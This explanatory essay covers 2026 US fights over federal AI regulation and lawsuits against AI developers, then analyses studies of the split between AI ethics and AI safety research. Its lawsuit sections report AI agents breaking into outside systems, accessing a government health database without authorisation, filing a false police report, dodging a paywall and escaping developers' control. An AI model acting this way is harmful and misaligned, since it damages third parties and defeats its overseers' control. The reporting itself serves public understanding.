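The White House kept pressing for one national AI standard in 2026, even when that meant opposing Republicans. In Utah, it sent legislators a letter calling a state bill on the most advanced models "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then defeated a sitting state senator. One election is weak evidence of voters' reasons, but defying the White House on AI evidently did not keep him from winning.

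In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to a report on ArcaMax. In exchange, developers with revenues above $500 million would publish their plans for catastrophic risks, release safety reports before deploying new models, report accidents, and submit to audits by government-licensed organisations.

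The draft satisfied hardly anyone beyond its sponsors and their allies. The conservative Republican Chip Roy called federal pre-emption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft let companies do their own cost-benefit analysis before releasing a high-risk model, even though they have a strong incentive to release it. Public Knowledge, which works on consumer rights and open technology, warned that the draft would bar states from imposing even light transparency rules.

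In July the sponsors introduced a rewritten bill, the FRONTIER Act, which applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047. Its pre-emption clause covers transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports, but leaves child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing to the states. Public Knowledge changed sides and endorsed the bill, according to a press release on the site Capitol Releases. In an earlier release on the same site, Nathan Calvin of Encode called the new bill "meaningfully better" but said important issues remained.

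Public Knowledge's reversal is some of the best available evidence of what held this coalition together. The rewrite met the group's central objection by exempting the subjects it works on from pre-emption. The group needed assurance that a law about AI escaping control would leave privacy law alone, but it did not have to be persuaded that AI might escape control.

On 19 November Trahan proposed another concession, "floor preemption", under which the federal law sets a minimum and states may keep or add stricter rules. A ceiling would instead bar states from demanding more than the federal law does. The change gives advocates most of what they had fought for since 2025 but leaves companies with roughly the problem they wanted Congress to solve.

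The industry's argument is about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from companies adopting AI faster, and the speed of adoption is the association's assumption. Fifty different reporting rules would be a nuisance, but most of the saving disappears if state laws slow adoption much less than the association supposes.

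Senate negotiators worked on their own draft. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or "the model evading its developer's controls", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026). The last of these is the same threat that appears in popular stories about rogue machines.

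Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill made some safety advocates "viscerally angry". Under the bill, evaluators would need no licence and could take payment from the companies whose models they checked. The government would have to convince a court before blocking anything, and the bill would override some state laws. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under current law.

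Anthropic defended the proposals as sensible policies it had advocated since June. It conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Amodei had opposed the 2025 ban partly because it came with no federal standard, so the company's position was less of a reversal than it looked. But the quarrel hurt Anthropic's old alliance with people in AI safety, many of whom had accepted its argument that a safety-minded company at the front of the field would have the influence to win strong laws. Hashim thought business interests had won instead.

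Both sides in this dispute told the same story about machines escaping control, but they disagreed about who should have the power to stop such a machine and how much proof should be required to use that power.

### A consumer-protection suit about human extinction

In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR described how AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests that summer. Campaigners quickly took these incidents to court.

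On 12 November four non-profits sued in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. The plaintiffs were Public Citizen, a consumer group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971; Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; the Irreplaceable Education Fund; and the Alliance for Secure AI. They told a judge that the companies' products "could kill us all", although Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes them as groups that focus on tech accountability, which sounds closer to AI ethics than to AI safety.

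No American law forbids endangering humanity with software, so the plaintiffs had to build their claim out of ordinary parts.

1. California treats conduct as a public nuisance if it harms the health of many people or interferes with their use of property. The plaintiffs say that AI systems which attack computers do this, and that more capable ones would do far worse.
2. The state's Unfair Competition Law lets people sue over business practices that other laws already forbid. The plaintiffs name five, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026): letting AI systems improve themselves, developing AI that matches or exceeds humans, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control.
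3. A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat, a kind of loss that California's Supreme Court accepted in a 2023 case about a medical association.
4. The law lets a court order a company to stop. The plaintiffs want the court to bar more capable systems, and also to bar AI from directing research into them, as EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports.

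Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with incidents involving AI systems, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and an agent that got round a paywall to read vote counts in Georgia. These incidents show that the companies could not reliably contain their systems. They are much weaker evidence that AI could cause human extinction, which would require far more than any of these incidents involved.

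The plaintiffs fill that gap by quoting the defendants. They cite Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", Elon Musk's remark about summoning the demon, and Anthropic's admission to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," they write. Bender had dismissed such warnings as unsubstantiated. The plaintiffs use them as evidence against the defendants, but the warnings help their case only if the executives meant what they said and had good grounds for it. Amodei's 25% also covers many bad outcomes short of extinction.

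A court has good reason to be cautious about this request. Judges often order a factory to stop polluting a river, but this order would halt a large part of an industry because of something that may happen later. By 13 November no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response. A separate suit makes the opposite complaint, that several of the companies illegally agreed to slow AI down.

*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) places the lawsuit just after midterm elections in which Democrats won back control of Congress and stressed the need for regulation. Such a suit can influence legislators even if it fails. Public Citizen's announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), put bioweapons and cyberattacks in the headline, and these threats are easier to explain to legislators than an intelligence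 explosion.

### The same break-ins with a different culprit

Four days later California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state also relied on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, but the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejected "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok". The state argued that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI had used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. It also alleged that the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

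The state's lawyers were doing boundary work for a practical reason. The state could fine a company, while blaming the machine could make the company look like another victim. The lawyers took their culprit, a powerful firm that puts other people at risk, from the inequality story, and the danger from the rogue-machine story. Later in the same document, they quoted current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". So they accepted the danger and rejected only the way films portray it. Price and Yudkowsky had tried to make that distinction for years, when events gave it much less support.

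Other states combined fears about harm to users with fears about advanced AI. Florida's Republican attorney general had sued OpenAI in June over harm to children and sought to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. In September the state asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They asked for financial penalties and for a ban on self-improving models unless OpenAI could ensure that these were aligned with human values, so a lawyer working on teenage suicide had apparently found the vocabulary of AI safety useful.

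According to Claims Journal, OpenAI said after Florida's September request that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The 2023 pause letter had unsuccessfully called for a similar pause. The lawsuits may have contributed to OpenAI's decision, but the company had also just lost control of its own agents, which was sufficient reason to pause.

### Did job loss bring people together?

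Neither the AI ethics nor the AI safety community had made mass unemployment its own subject, so it could have been good common ground, since neither side had to concede an old argument. By 2025, people with little else in common were talking about it.

| Who | What they said about jobs | What they proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years | Warning the public, and perhaps a tax on AI use |
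| Steve Bannon | AI would wipe out the office and technology jobs that people need in their twenties | A ban on superintelligence |
| Senator Bernie Sanders, independent | AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years | A 32-hour week without loss of pay, and a tax on robots |
| Senator Josh Hawley, Republican | AI was already replacing American workers | Making companies report layoffs caused by AI |

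The forecasts vary in reliability. Sanders's staff got their total by asking ChatGPT how much of each occupation machines could do, a method that has the weaknesses of the 47% estimate and some new ones. Amodei knows what his models can do but has no special knowledge of labour markets, and Jensen Huang, then the head of the chip maker Nvidia, publicly disagreed with him. Hawley repeated the 10–20% range when he introduced his bill with the Democrat Mark Warner in November 2025. A union president had brought the job-loss story to Congress in 1955, and by 2025 one of its main sources was Amodei, the head of a company selling AI.

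Sanders and Hawley both linked concerns about jobs to concerns about controlling AI. In a July 2025 interview, Sanders said that knowledgeable people feared humans might be unable to control AI, and that this was not science fiction. That September, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory federal testing of advanced models, partly to find out how likely a loss of control was. For these politicians, the three stories seem to have merged into one about unaccountable companies.

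The best evidence of a coalition between organisations is a joint letter to Congress that the Economic Policy Institute published. The signatories, who include the AFL-CIO and the Communications Workers of America, call for federal guardrails "to help working people navigate the growing use of AI". Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaign on catastrophic risk, signed alongside Data & Society and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which mostly study discrimination, surveillance and other harms from systems already in use. In 2023, groups like these wrote separate letters.

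The Alliance for Secure AI, a plaintiff in the November suit, also asked Congress to follow a Senate bill on AI standards with legislation on AI's "full impact on American workers and families" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*). Gizmodo quoted a statement whose praise for the June draft began, "It protects workers."

But these groups tend to leave jobs out when they have to write something enforceable. SB 1047 had no clause about employment, and none of the five practices in the November complaint concerns work. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presented the FRONTIER Act as protection from catastrophic risk and a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The groups have the same difficulty AI ethics researchers had a decade earlier, since replacing workers with machines may be legal.

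The proposals in the table also address different problems. A shorter working week costs employers money whether or not AI advances further, while a ban on superintelligence would do little for someone whom an existing chatbot has replaced. A law requiring companies to count layoffs might attract all four people, but mainly because it leaves open what to do about the layoffs. Job loss gave the coalitions a reason to meet and a way to talk to voters, but few policies they could all support.

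### What the polls can say

Ordinary Americans seem to hold several of these fears at once. In a survey that the Pew Research Center published in April 2025, 56% of adults were very or extremely concerned about AI leading to job loss, and 55% about bias in decisions made by AI. Among the about 1,000 AI experts Pew also surveyed, 55% were that concerned about bias, but only 25% about job loss. These experts came from many parts of AI and were not a sample of the AI ethics and AI safety communities. Even so, the gap over job loss fits the history of that fear, which specialists had set aside but the public had not.

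Pew's list did not include machines escaping control. The Future of Life Institute asked about it more directly in a poll of 2,000 American adults for its 2025 statement. About 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute commissioned the poll and chose the wording as part of a campaign, and most people will agree that something dangerous should be made safe first. The poll also predates the break-ins of 2026, which may well have made loss of control easier to imagine.

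High ratings for each fear can't show that one of them links the others. People can rate job loss, bias and loss of control as equally worrying without having to choose between them, but campaigners have to give one up whenever a bill has room for only two.

### Common beliefs or a common opponent

Concern about catastrophe did spread to some groups that had started with other issues. Encode first worked on risk scores and later came to worry about catastrophe. Public Citizen, which had campaigned for consumers for half a century, told a court that the warnings of extinction had scientific support. It said so in a complaint, which is written to win, but a group that didn't believe in the danger could have brought an easier suit, for instance about children or privacy.

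Most of the cooperation needs no such explanation. In 2025 the groups opposed a ban that threatened all of their laws, and they needed to agree only on deleting it. In 2026 Public Knowledge joined once the bill left alone the issues that Public Knowledge works on. Bannon and Rice agreed on a text of only 30 words. Narayanan observed that the ethics and safety camps benefit from each other's work but remain unwilling to cooperate. That seems slightly too pessimistic given the November suit and the letter about working people.

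In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators and of driving a frenzy of state laws. If he was right, the unions and consumer groups in these alliances had been helping a large company burden its smaller rivals. The leaked bill gives his accusation some support, since Anthropic did want federal law to override some state laws. But it is also evidence that Anthropic doesn't control the coalition, because safety advocates turned on the company within days.

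In 2023, Gebru, Bender and their co-authors objected to shifting responsibility onto machines, and their objection applies to anyone whose lawsuit now leads with rogue agents. California's lawyers found one way to address it by keeping the agents in their case but blaming the company. The four non-profits came closer to adopting the executives' own account of the future. If a judge finds that account speculative, that could also weaken the plainer claims about hacked computers.

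A broad coalition also leaves some issues out. Defending the right of states to regulate AI did not commit conservatives to Colorado's rules against algorithmic discrimination, which the Trump administration had singled out for attack. Such a coalition can protect a state's power to pass a law like Colorado's, but it can't easily campaign for the law itself. The Ad Hoc Committee had put Black unemployment near the centre of its case in 1964, but race does not appear in the 30-word superintelligence statement or among the five practices in the November suit.

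## How deep the split is, and other explanations for it

Advocates from AI ethics and AI safety now sign some of the same letters to Congress, but researchers still mostly write papers with others in their own field. In the largest study of the question, Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of the co-authorship links they counted were between researchers in the same field.

Roytburg and Miller began with all 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They listed 114 phrases typical of safety research, such as "reward hacking", and 102 typical of ethics research, such as "disparate impact". They then used a language model to check the title and abstract of every paper that contained at least one phrase, and to discard papers that weren't really about either subject. That left 6,442 papers. They called a paper pure if all its phrases came from one list and mixed if they came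 from both. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones.

### A network of six authors

In a hypothetical network of six researchers, Ann, Ben and Cara work on safety, while Dev, Eli and Fay work on ethics. Two people are linked if they have written a paper together. Ann, Ben and Cara have all written with one another (three links), Dev has written with Eli and with Fay (two links), and Cara has written with Dev (one link). Five of the six links stay within one side, so the network's homophily (the share of links that join people of the same kind) is 83.3%.

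The share is lower when each side is counted separately. Four links involve a safety researcher, and three of those (75%) stay within safety. Three involve an ethics researcher, and two of those (67%) stay within ethics. In the real network, the shares are 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. If the six researchers had picked partners at random, about 40% of links would stay within one side, because 6 of the 15 possible pairs do. Random choice in the real network would give about half.

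Cara and Dev are also the only link between the two groups, so if Cara retires, Ann and Ben lose all contact with ethics. Roytburg and Miller report that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two communities. (In their abstract they attribute these links to 5% of papers, but the table behind the claim counts authors.) The share was still 86.4% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Most co-authorship networks depend on a few people with many collaborators, so the 88.1% figure is weak evidence that contact between ethics and safety is unusually fragile.

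Of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random, which supports the idea of a split. But surprisingly, only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors are that close, so a typical ethics researcher is slightly easier to reach from safety than from elsewhere in ethics. AI ethics seems to be a fairly loose collection of groups.

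### Why 83.1% is probably too high

The labels and the links come from the same papers, so a purely safety author can never share a paper with a purely ethics author. Any paper they wrote together would change at least one of their labels. Suppose Cara and Dev's joint paper used a safety technique to find racial bias. Its phrases would come from both lists, so Cara and Dev would both become mixed authors. If Roytburg and Miller had counted only pure authors, homophily would necessarily have been 100%.

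Roytburg and Miller must therefore have assigned at least some mixed authors to a side, though they don't explain how. The network leaves out anyone with a single paper, and 2,328 of the remaining 4,564 authors (51%) are mixed. The 83.1% is best read as measuring which way people lean. It can't describe collaboration between people who are "exclusively focused" on one subject, as they put it.

Using the same papers both to label authors and to link them also pushes the figure up. When five people write a paper with only safety phrases, the paper adds ten links between them and moves all five towards the safety label. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this, because it breaks the connection between people's labels and their papers. A fairer test would take each pair of co-authors and label each person using only papers written without the other. It would probably give a lower figure,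 though still well above half.

The phrases cause errors in the other direction. "Testing" and "validation" count as safety terms and "transparency" as an ethics term, so an ordinary fairness paper that mentions validation is counted as mixed. In a check on 225 papers sorted by hand, the safety phrases wrongly picked out 41.3% of the papers they should have ignored, and the ethics phrases 56%. Roytburg and Miller added the language model for this reason, but they used it only to choose which papers to keep and still used the phrases to assign papers to a side. So the 51% is probably too high as well.

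The study also leaves out preprints and blog posts, where much AI safety work appears, so some of the people most worried about extinction may not be in the network.

### What the papers are about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared research topics instead of people. They collected 1,770 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers. One of the two researchers read every title and abstract in random order and assigned each paper up to three risks from a list. The table shows how often some of these risks came up.

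| Risk on the ethics list | Times | Risk on the safety list | Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in automated decisions | 843 | Poor choices in designing a model | 282 |
| Lack of good measures of fairness | 319 | Inputs unlike the training data | 140 |
| Gaps in liability and accountability | 161 | Goals such as gaining power that serve many other goals | 120 |
| Software that manages or watches workers | 22 | Systems that improve themselves | 37 |
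| Unequal wages, lost jobs and mass unemployment | 15 | Systems that resist being shut down | 34 |

Job loss came up only 15 times on the ethics side, less than 1% of the number of ethics papers, and does not appear on the safety list. These counts would miss papers that mentioned jobs only in passing, and economists publish elsewhere. Even so, this is strong evidence against the simple idea that researchers study whatever the public fears, because machines taking jobs has been one of the most prominent popular stories since 1950 and neither community made it a major subject.

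The rogue-machine story has a larger place, but most of the safety papers deal with fairly ordinary engineering faults. This is partly because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included work from broad laboratories such as Google Research and Meta. A narrower sample would probably contain more about machines that escape control.

The two fields also overlap, despite their public quarrels. Both study what happens when the world changes after a model's training, though safety researchers usually ask whether the model still works, while ethics researchers ask whether it is still fair. Both try to find out what people value and build those values into machines. Their methods differ more. Ethics researchers often design systems together with the people affected, which safety researchers almost never do. Ethics researchers had not taken up the safety field's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning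 for problems.

The language of ethics and safety papers has become more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to the average ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike. If the change is real, though, it suggests that the subjects the two fields study are converging faster than their researchers are.

### Four ways to treat the other side

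Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways the communities deal with each other. In radical confrontation, people try to discredit the other side. In disengagement, they refuse to discuss the disagreement, perhaps by calling it personal drama and going back to technical work. In compartmentalised coexistence, they politely divide the work. In critical bridging, they work on common problems while being open about their differences.

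Most of these are easy to find in the history of the dispute. Much of the argument in 2023 was confrontation. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is an example of coexistence, because it named fairness as important but left the work on it to others. Karvonen and Marks came close to bridging when they used a safety technique to remove racial bias from a hiring model.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not count how often each mode occurs, so their scheme can't show how hostile the communities are. They recommend bridging, but accept that confrontation is sometimes useful because a compromise may let companies look responsible without changing anything. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors had a similar reason for attacking the pause letter, since they thought its language helped companies avoid blame.

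### Was there ever a whole to split?

Roytburg and Miller call the division a "schism". Emily Bender objected to that word in 2023, after two journalists asked her about it. In a passage reproduced by the website OODA Loop, she argued that a schism is a break in "something that once was a whole", and that no such whole had existed.

She is mostly right about people and institutions. The Singularity Institute grew out of a mailing list of transhumanists. The fairness conference grew out of workshops on machine learning, and its members drew on a much older tradition of criticism. Neither the workshops nor that tradition came from people who feared superintelligence. Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the tradition from Joseph Weizenbaum's warnings in the 1970s to later work on racism in search engines. Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote in this tradition, listed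 four reasons in 1996 why it is hard to hold anyone responsible for a computer's mistakes: many people contribute to each system, software licences deny liability, programmers treat bugs as normal, and people are tempted to blame the machine.

The two communities did have some common ground, however. An essay in Public Seminar (2024) traces AI ethics partly to machine ethics and robot ethics, whose first researchers asked whether a computer could make moral decisions or deserve rights. People worried about superintelligence took part in the same discussions, and in 2004 the Singularity Institute called its subject "AI ethics". Yampolskiy and Fox later rejected machine ethics in favor of safety, while most of AI ethics moved on to bias and accountability. But most members of both communities had never belonged to this small shared field.

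Some philosophers would define AI safety broadly enough to include AI ethics. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the obvious definition of the field is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. By that standard, the investigation of COMPAS was AI safety research. The paper also finds that members of the safety community often speak and act as if their field were narrower. It makes a reasonable case for the broader definition, but the two communities would still have separate histories if people adopted it.

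If Bender is right that the two groups began separately, no event had to drive them apart. It is harder to explain why they stayed separate once they were studying the same systems.

### Different training

The split may be partly due to differences in how the two groups learned to do research. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, notes that AI ethics draws on contributions from philosophy, law, political theory, social science and computer science, among other fields. AI safety has drawn more heavily on computer science and mathematics. *Measuring the Machine* treats the whole dispute as one between functionalists, who study a model's behavior largely in isolation, and constructivists, who think its meaning depends on the society around the model.

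The survey by Bo and colleagues gives this some support. Technical researchers valued studies of human subjects less than their colleagues did, and worked less often with people from other disciplines. Several interviewees criticised the technical habit of reducing a complicated harm to a single score. Engineers have the opposite complaint, that it is hard to turn a demand for "justice" into a change to a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument.

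Researchers' training explains the absence of job loss from the debate better than the popular stories do. Economists had taken up the question by 1966, and they had the data and methods to study it. Differences in training also explain why two people can study the same opaque model and have little to say to each other.

Many AI ethics researchers are computer scientists or statisticians. Alexandra Chouldechova's proof about risk scores is as mathematical as most work in AI safety, so a gap in technical skill can't be what separates her from that field. Differences in training also don't normally lead to public accusations of fearmongering. The rogue-machine story helps explain those accusations, because it gave each side a familiar caricature of the other.

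### Different donors

AI safety has relied heavily on effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find where money and careers do the most good. Many of them concluded that preventing human extinction was among the best options. Open Philanthropy, which is closely tied to the movement, made the record gift to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2018. The Ford Foundation, by contrast, funded work by the Algorithmic Justice League and Gebru's institute on present harms.

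The money built a community as well as research groups. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes how this community formed through career advice, online forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and had its own ideas about what counts as knowledge. A student could learn about AI risk on a forum, get advice about jobs and enter a competition without meeting anyone who studied discrimination. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about extinction escaped academia's baggage by building their own intellectual world, but perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths. Members of the community then moved into companies, universities and policy organisations, according to Princeton CITP's announcement of a talk by Ahmed.

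This explains how a small and unfashionable subject came to offer careers, which the popular stories can't explain. Films about killer robots had existed for decades without creating paid work on reward functions.

Money is a weaker explanation of how the division began. Yudkowsky dismissed disputes over ordinary AI programs as "ordinary politics" in 2003, years before effective altruism had a name. Donors also had to learn about the danger from someone. Elon Musk had just compared AI to summoning a demon when he supplied most of the money for the Future of Life Institute's first grants in 2015. This shows that the donors and the stories were not separate influences, though not that the image persuaded him to give.

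Researchers also disagree about the size of the imbalance in money and talent. Bristow and colleagues report that ethics researchers think safety has taken a disproportionate share of both, and that some people in safety deny this. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding out of their study but thought it might be one of the main causes of confrontation. To settle the question, someone would need to add up grants and company budgets for both fields and decide how to count projects that involve both.

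### Separate conferences and employers

Roytburg and Miller think that separate conferences, funding streams and university departments keep the communities apart. This is probably the best explanation of their own result, because people tend to write papers with those they work beside or meet at conferences. It explains why researchers with overlapping subjects seldom write together, which no popular story does.

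It explains less about how the division started, since people founded those conferences because they already had different interests. A shared venue may not be enough to end the division. Even the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the communities together, tends to put their subjects in separate tracks in its calls for papers.

Employers can also create resentment between groups that already work separately. Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper about present harms, and AI companies later hired many people to work on alignment. That history explains some of the anger better than films do. Separate institutions alone would not explain it, because heart surgeons and dentists also have their own conferences and seldom criticize each other publicly.

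### Gender, race and politics

Ethics researchers often say that AI safety consists mainly of highly educated white men from fairly wealthy, secular backgrounds, and that this affects which dangers they notice. Bristow and colleagues report this criticism and think that differences in background and privilege may partly explain differences in values, but they don't measure the makeup of either community.

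The idea is plausible. Joy Buolamwini discovered that face-detection software worked poorly on dark skin after it failed to detect her own face. The memoir of the SL4 mailing list names six prominent people from that period, only one of them a woman. These examples help explain why some people found bias urgent while others could overlook it. Popular stories about robots don't explain that difference, because both groups had seen the same films.

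Yet people's backgrounds don't determine what they believe. Encode first worked on racial bias in risk scores and later took up catastrophic risk. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, which included both communities, more than 90% of respondents lived in North America or Europe, and about two-thirds had a PhD or were completing one. So the two sides may have more in common with each other than with most of the people they want to protect.

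The political differences between the two camps have changed. According to Bill Hibbard, most members of SL4 opposed regulation in 2003. By 2024, AI safety groups were sponsoring laws, yet the split remained. A deeper moral difference may have lasted longer. Bristow and colleagues describe AI safety as mainly utilitarian, seeking the greatest benefit for the greatest number, including future generations. They describe AI ethics as egalitarian or prioritarian, giving special weight to people who are worst off. Someone who counts future generations equally can put preventing a small chance of extinction ahead of preventing an injustice that is certain to happen today, while a prioritarian may insist on helping the people being harmed now. Gebru and Torres trace the utilitarian view to a set of ideologies with disreputable origins, but the two views would conflict whatever their history.

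### Evidence about the future

Bristow and colleagues suggest that the dispute stems partly from disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is. Most AI safety researchers expect that developers could eventually build it, while AI ethics researchers tend to think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Anyone who accepts one of these estimates will find the other side's priorities hard to defend.

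The estimates reflect a disagreement about what counts as evidence. AI ethics grew by documenting harm that had already happened, as ProPublica did with court records. AI safety researchers try to act before the harm happens, so they rely more on forecasts, theory and experiments in artificial settings. Ethics researchers accuse them of inventing probabilities. Safety researchers answer that ethics researchers dismiss the danger without a proper argument, and that the risk of extinction has to be addressed before there is a documented case.

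This explains more of the intellectual dispute than the popular stories do. It explains why people from both communities can learn from the program that mistook asthma for a sign of low risk, yet disagree completely about superintelligence. It also explains why Yudkowsky and Hibbard disagreed about regulation even though both expected machines to surpass people. Their disagreement depended largely on how fast that would happen.

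If the disagreement is about evidence, documented failures of control should narrow it. The break-ins of 2026 have begun to test this. California and Public Citizen both used warnings of catastrophe in the lawsuits that followed, but they had legal reasons to choose the strongest language available, and neither is a research group. Roytburg and Miller's data end in 2025, so they can't show whether researchers' views have changed too.

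Different standards of evidence don't explain why critics so often called the fear of uncontrolled AI "science fiction" rather than "unproven". Bender's encyclopedia article gives popular stories a role, arguing that scientists who talk about thinking machines draw on what their audiences already know from science fiction. Journalists do the same, even when the scientists mean something else, as they did when covering Huw Price's centre in 2012.
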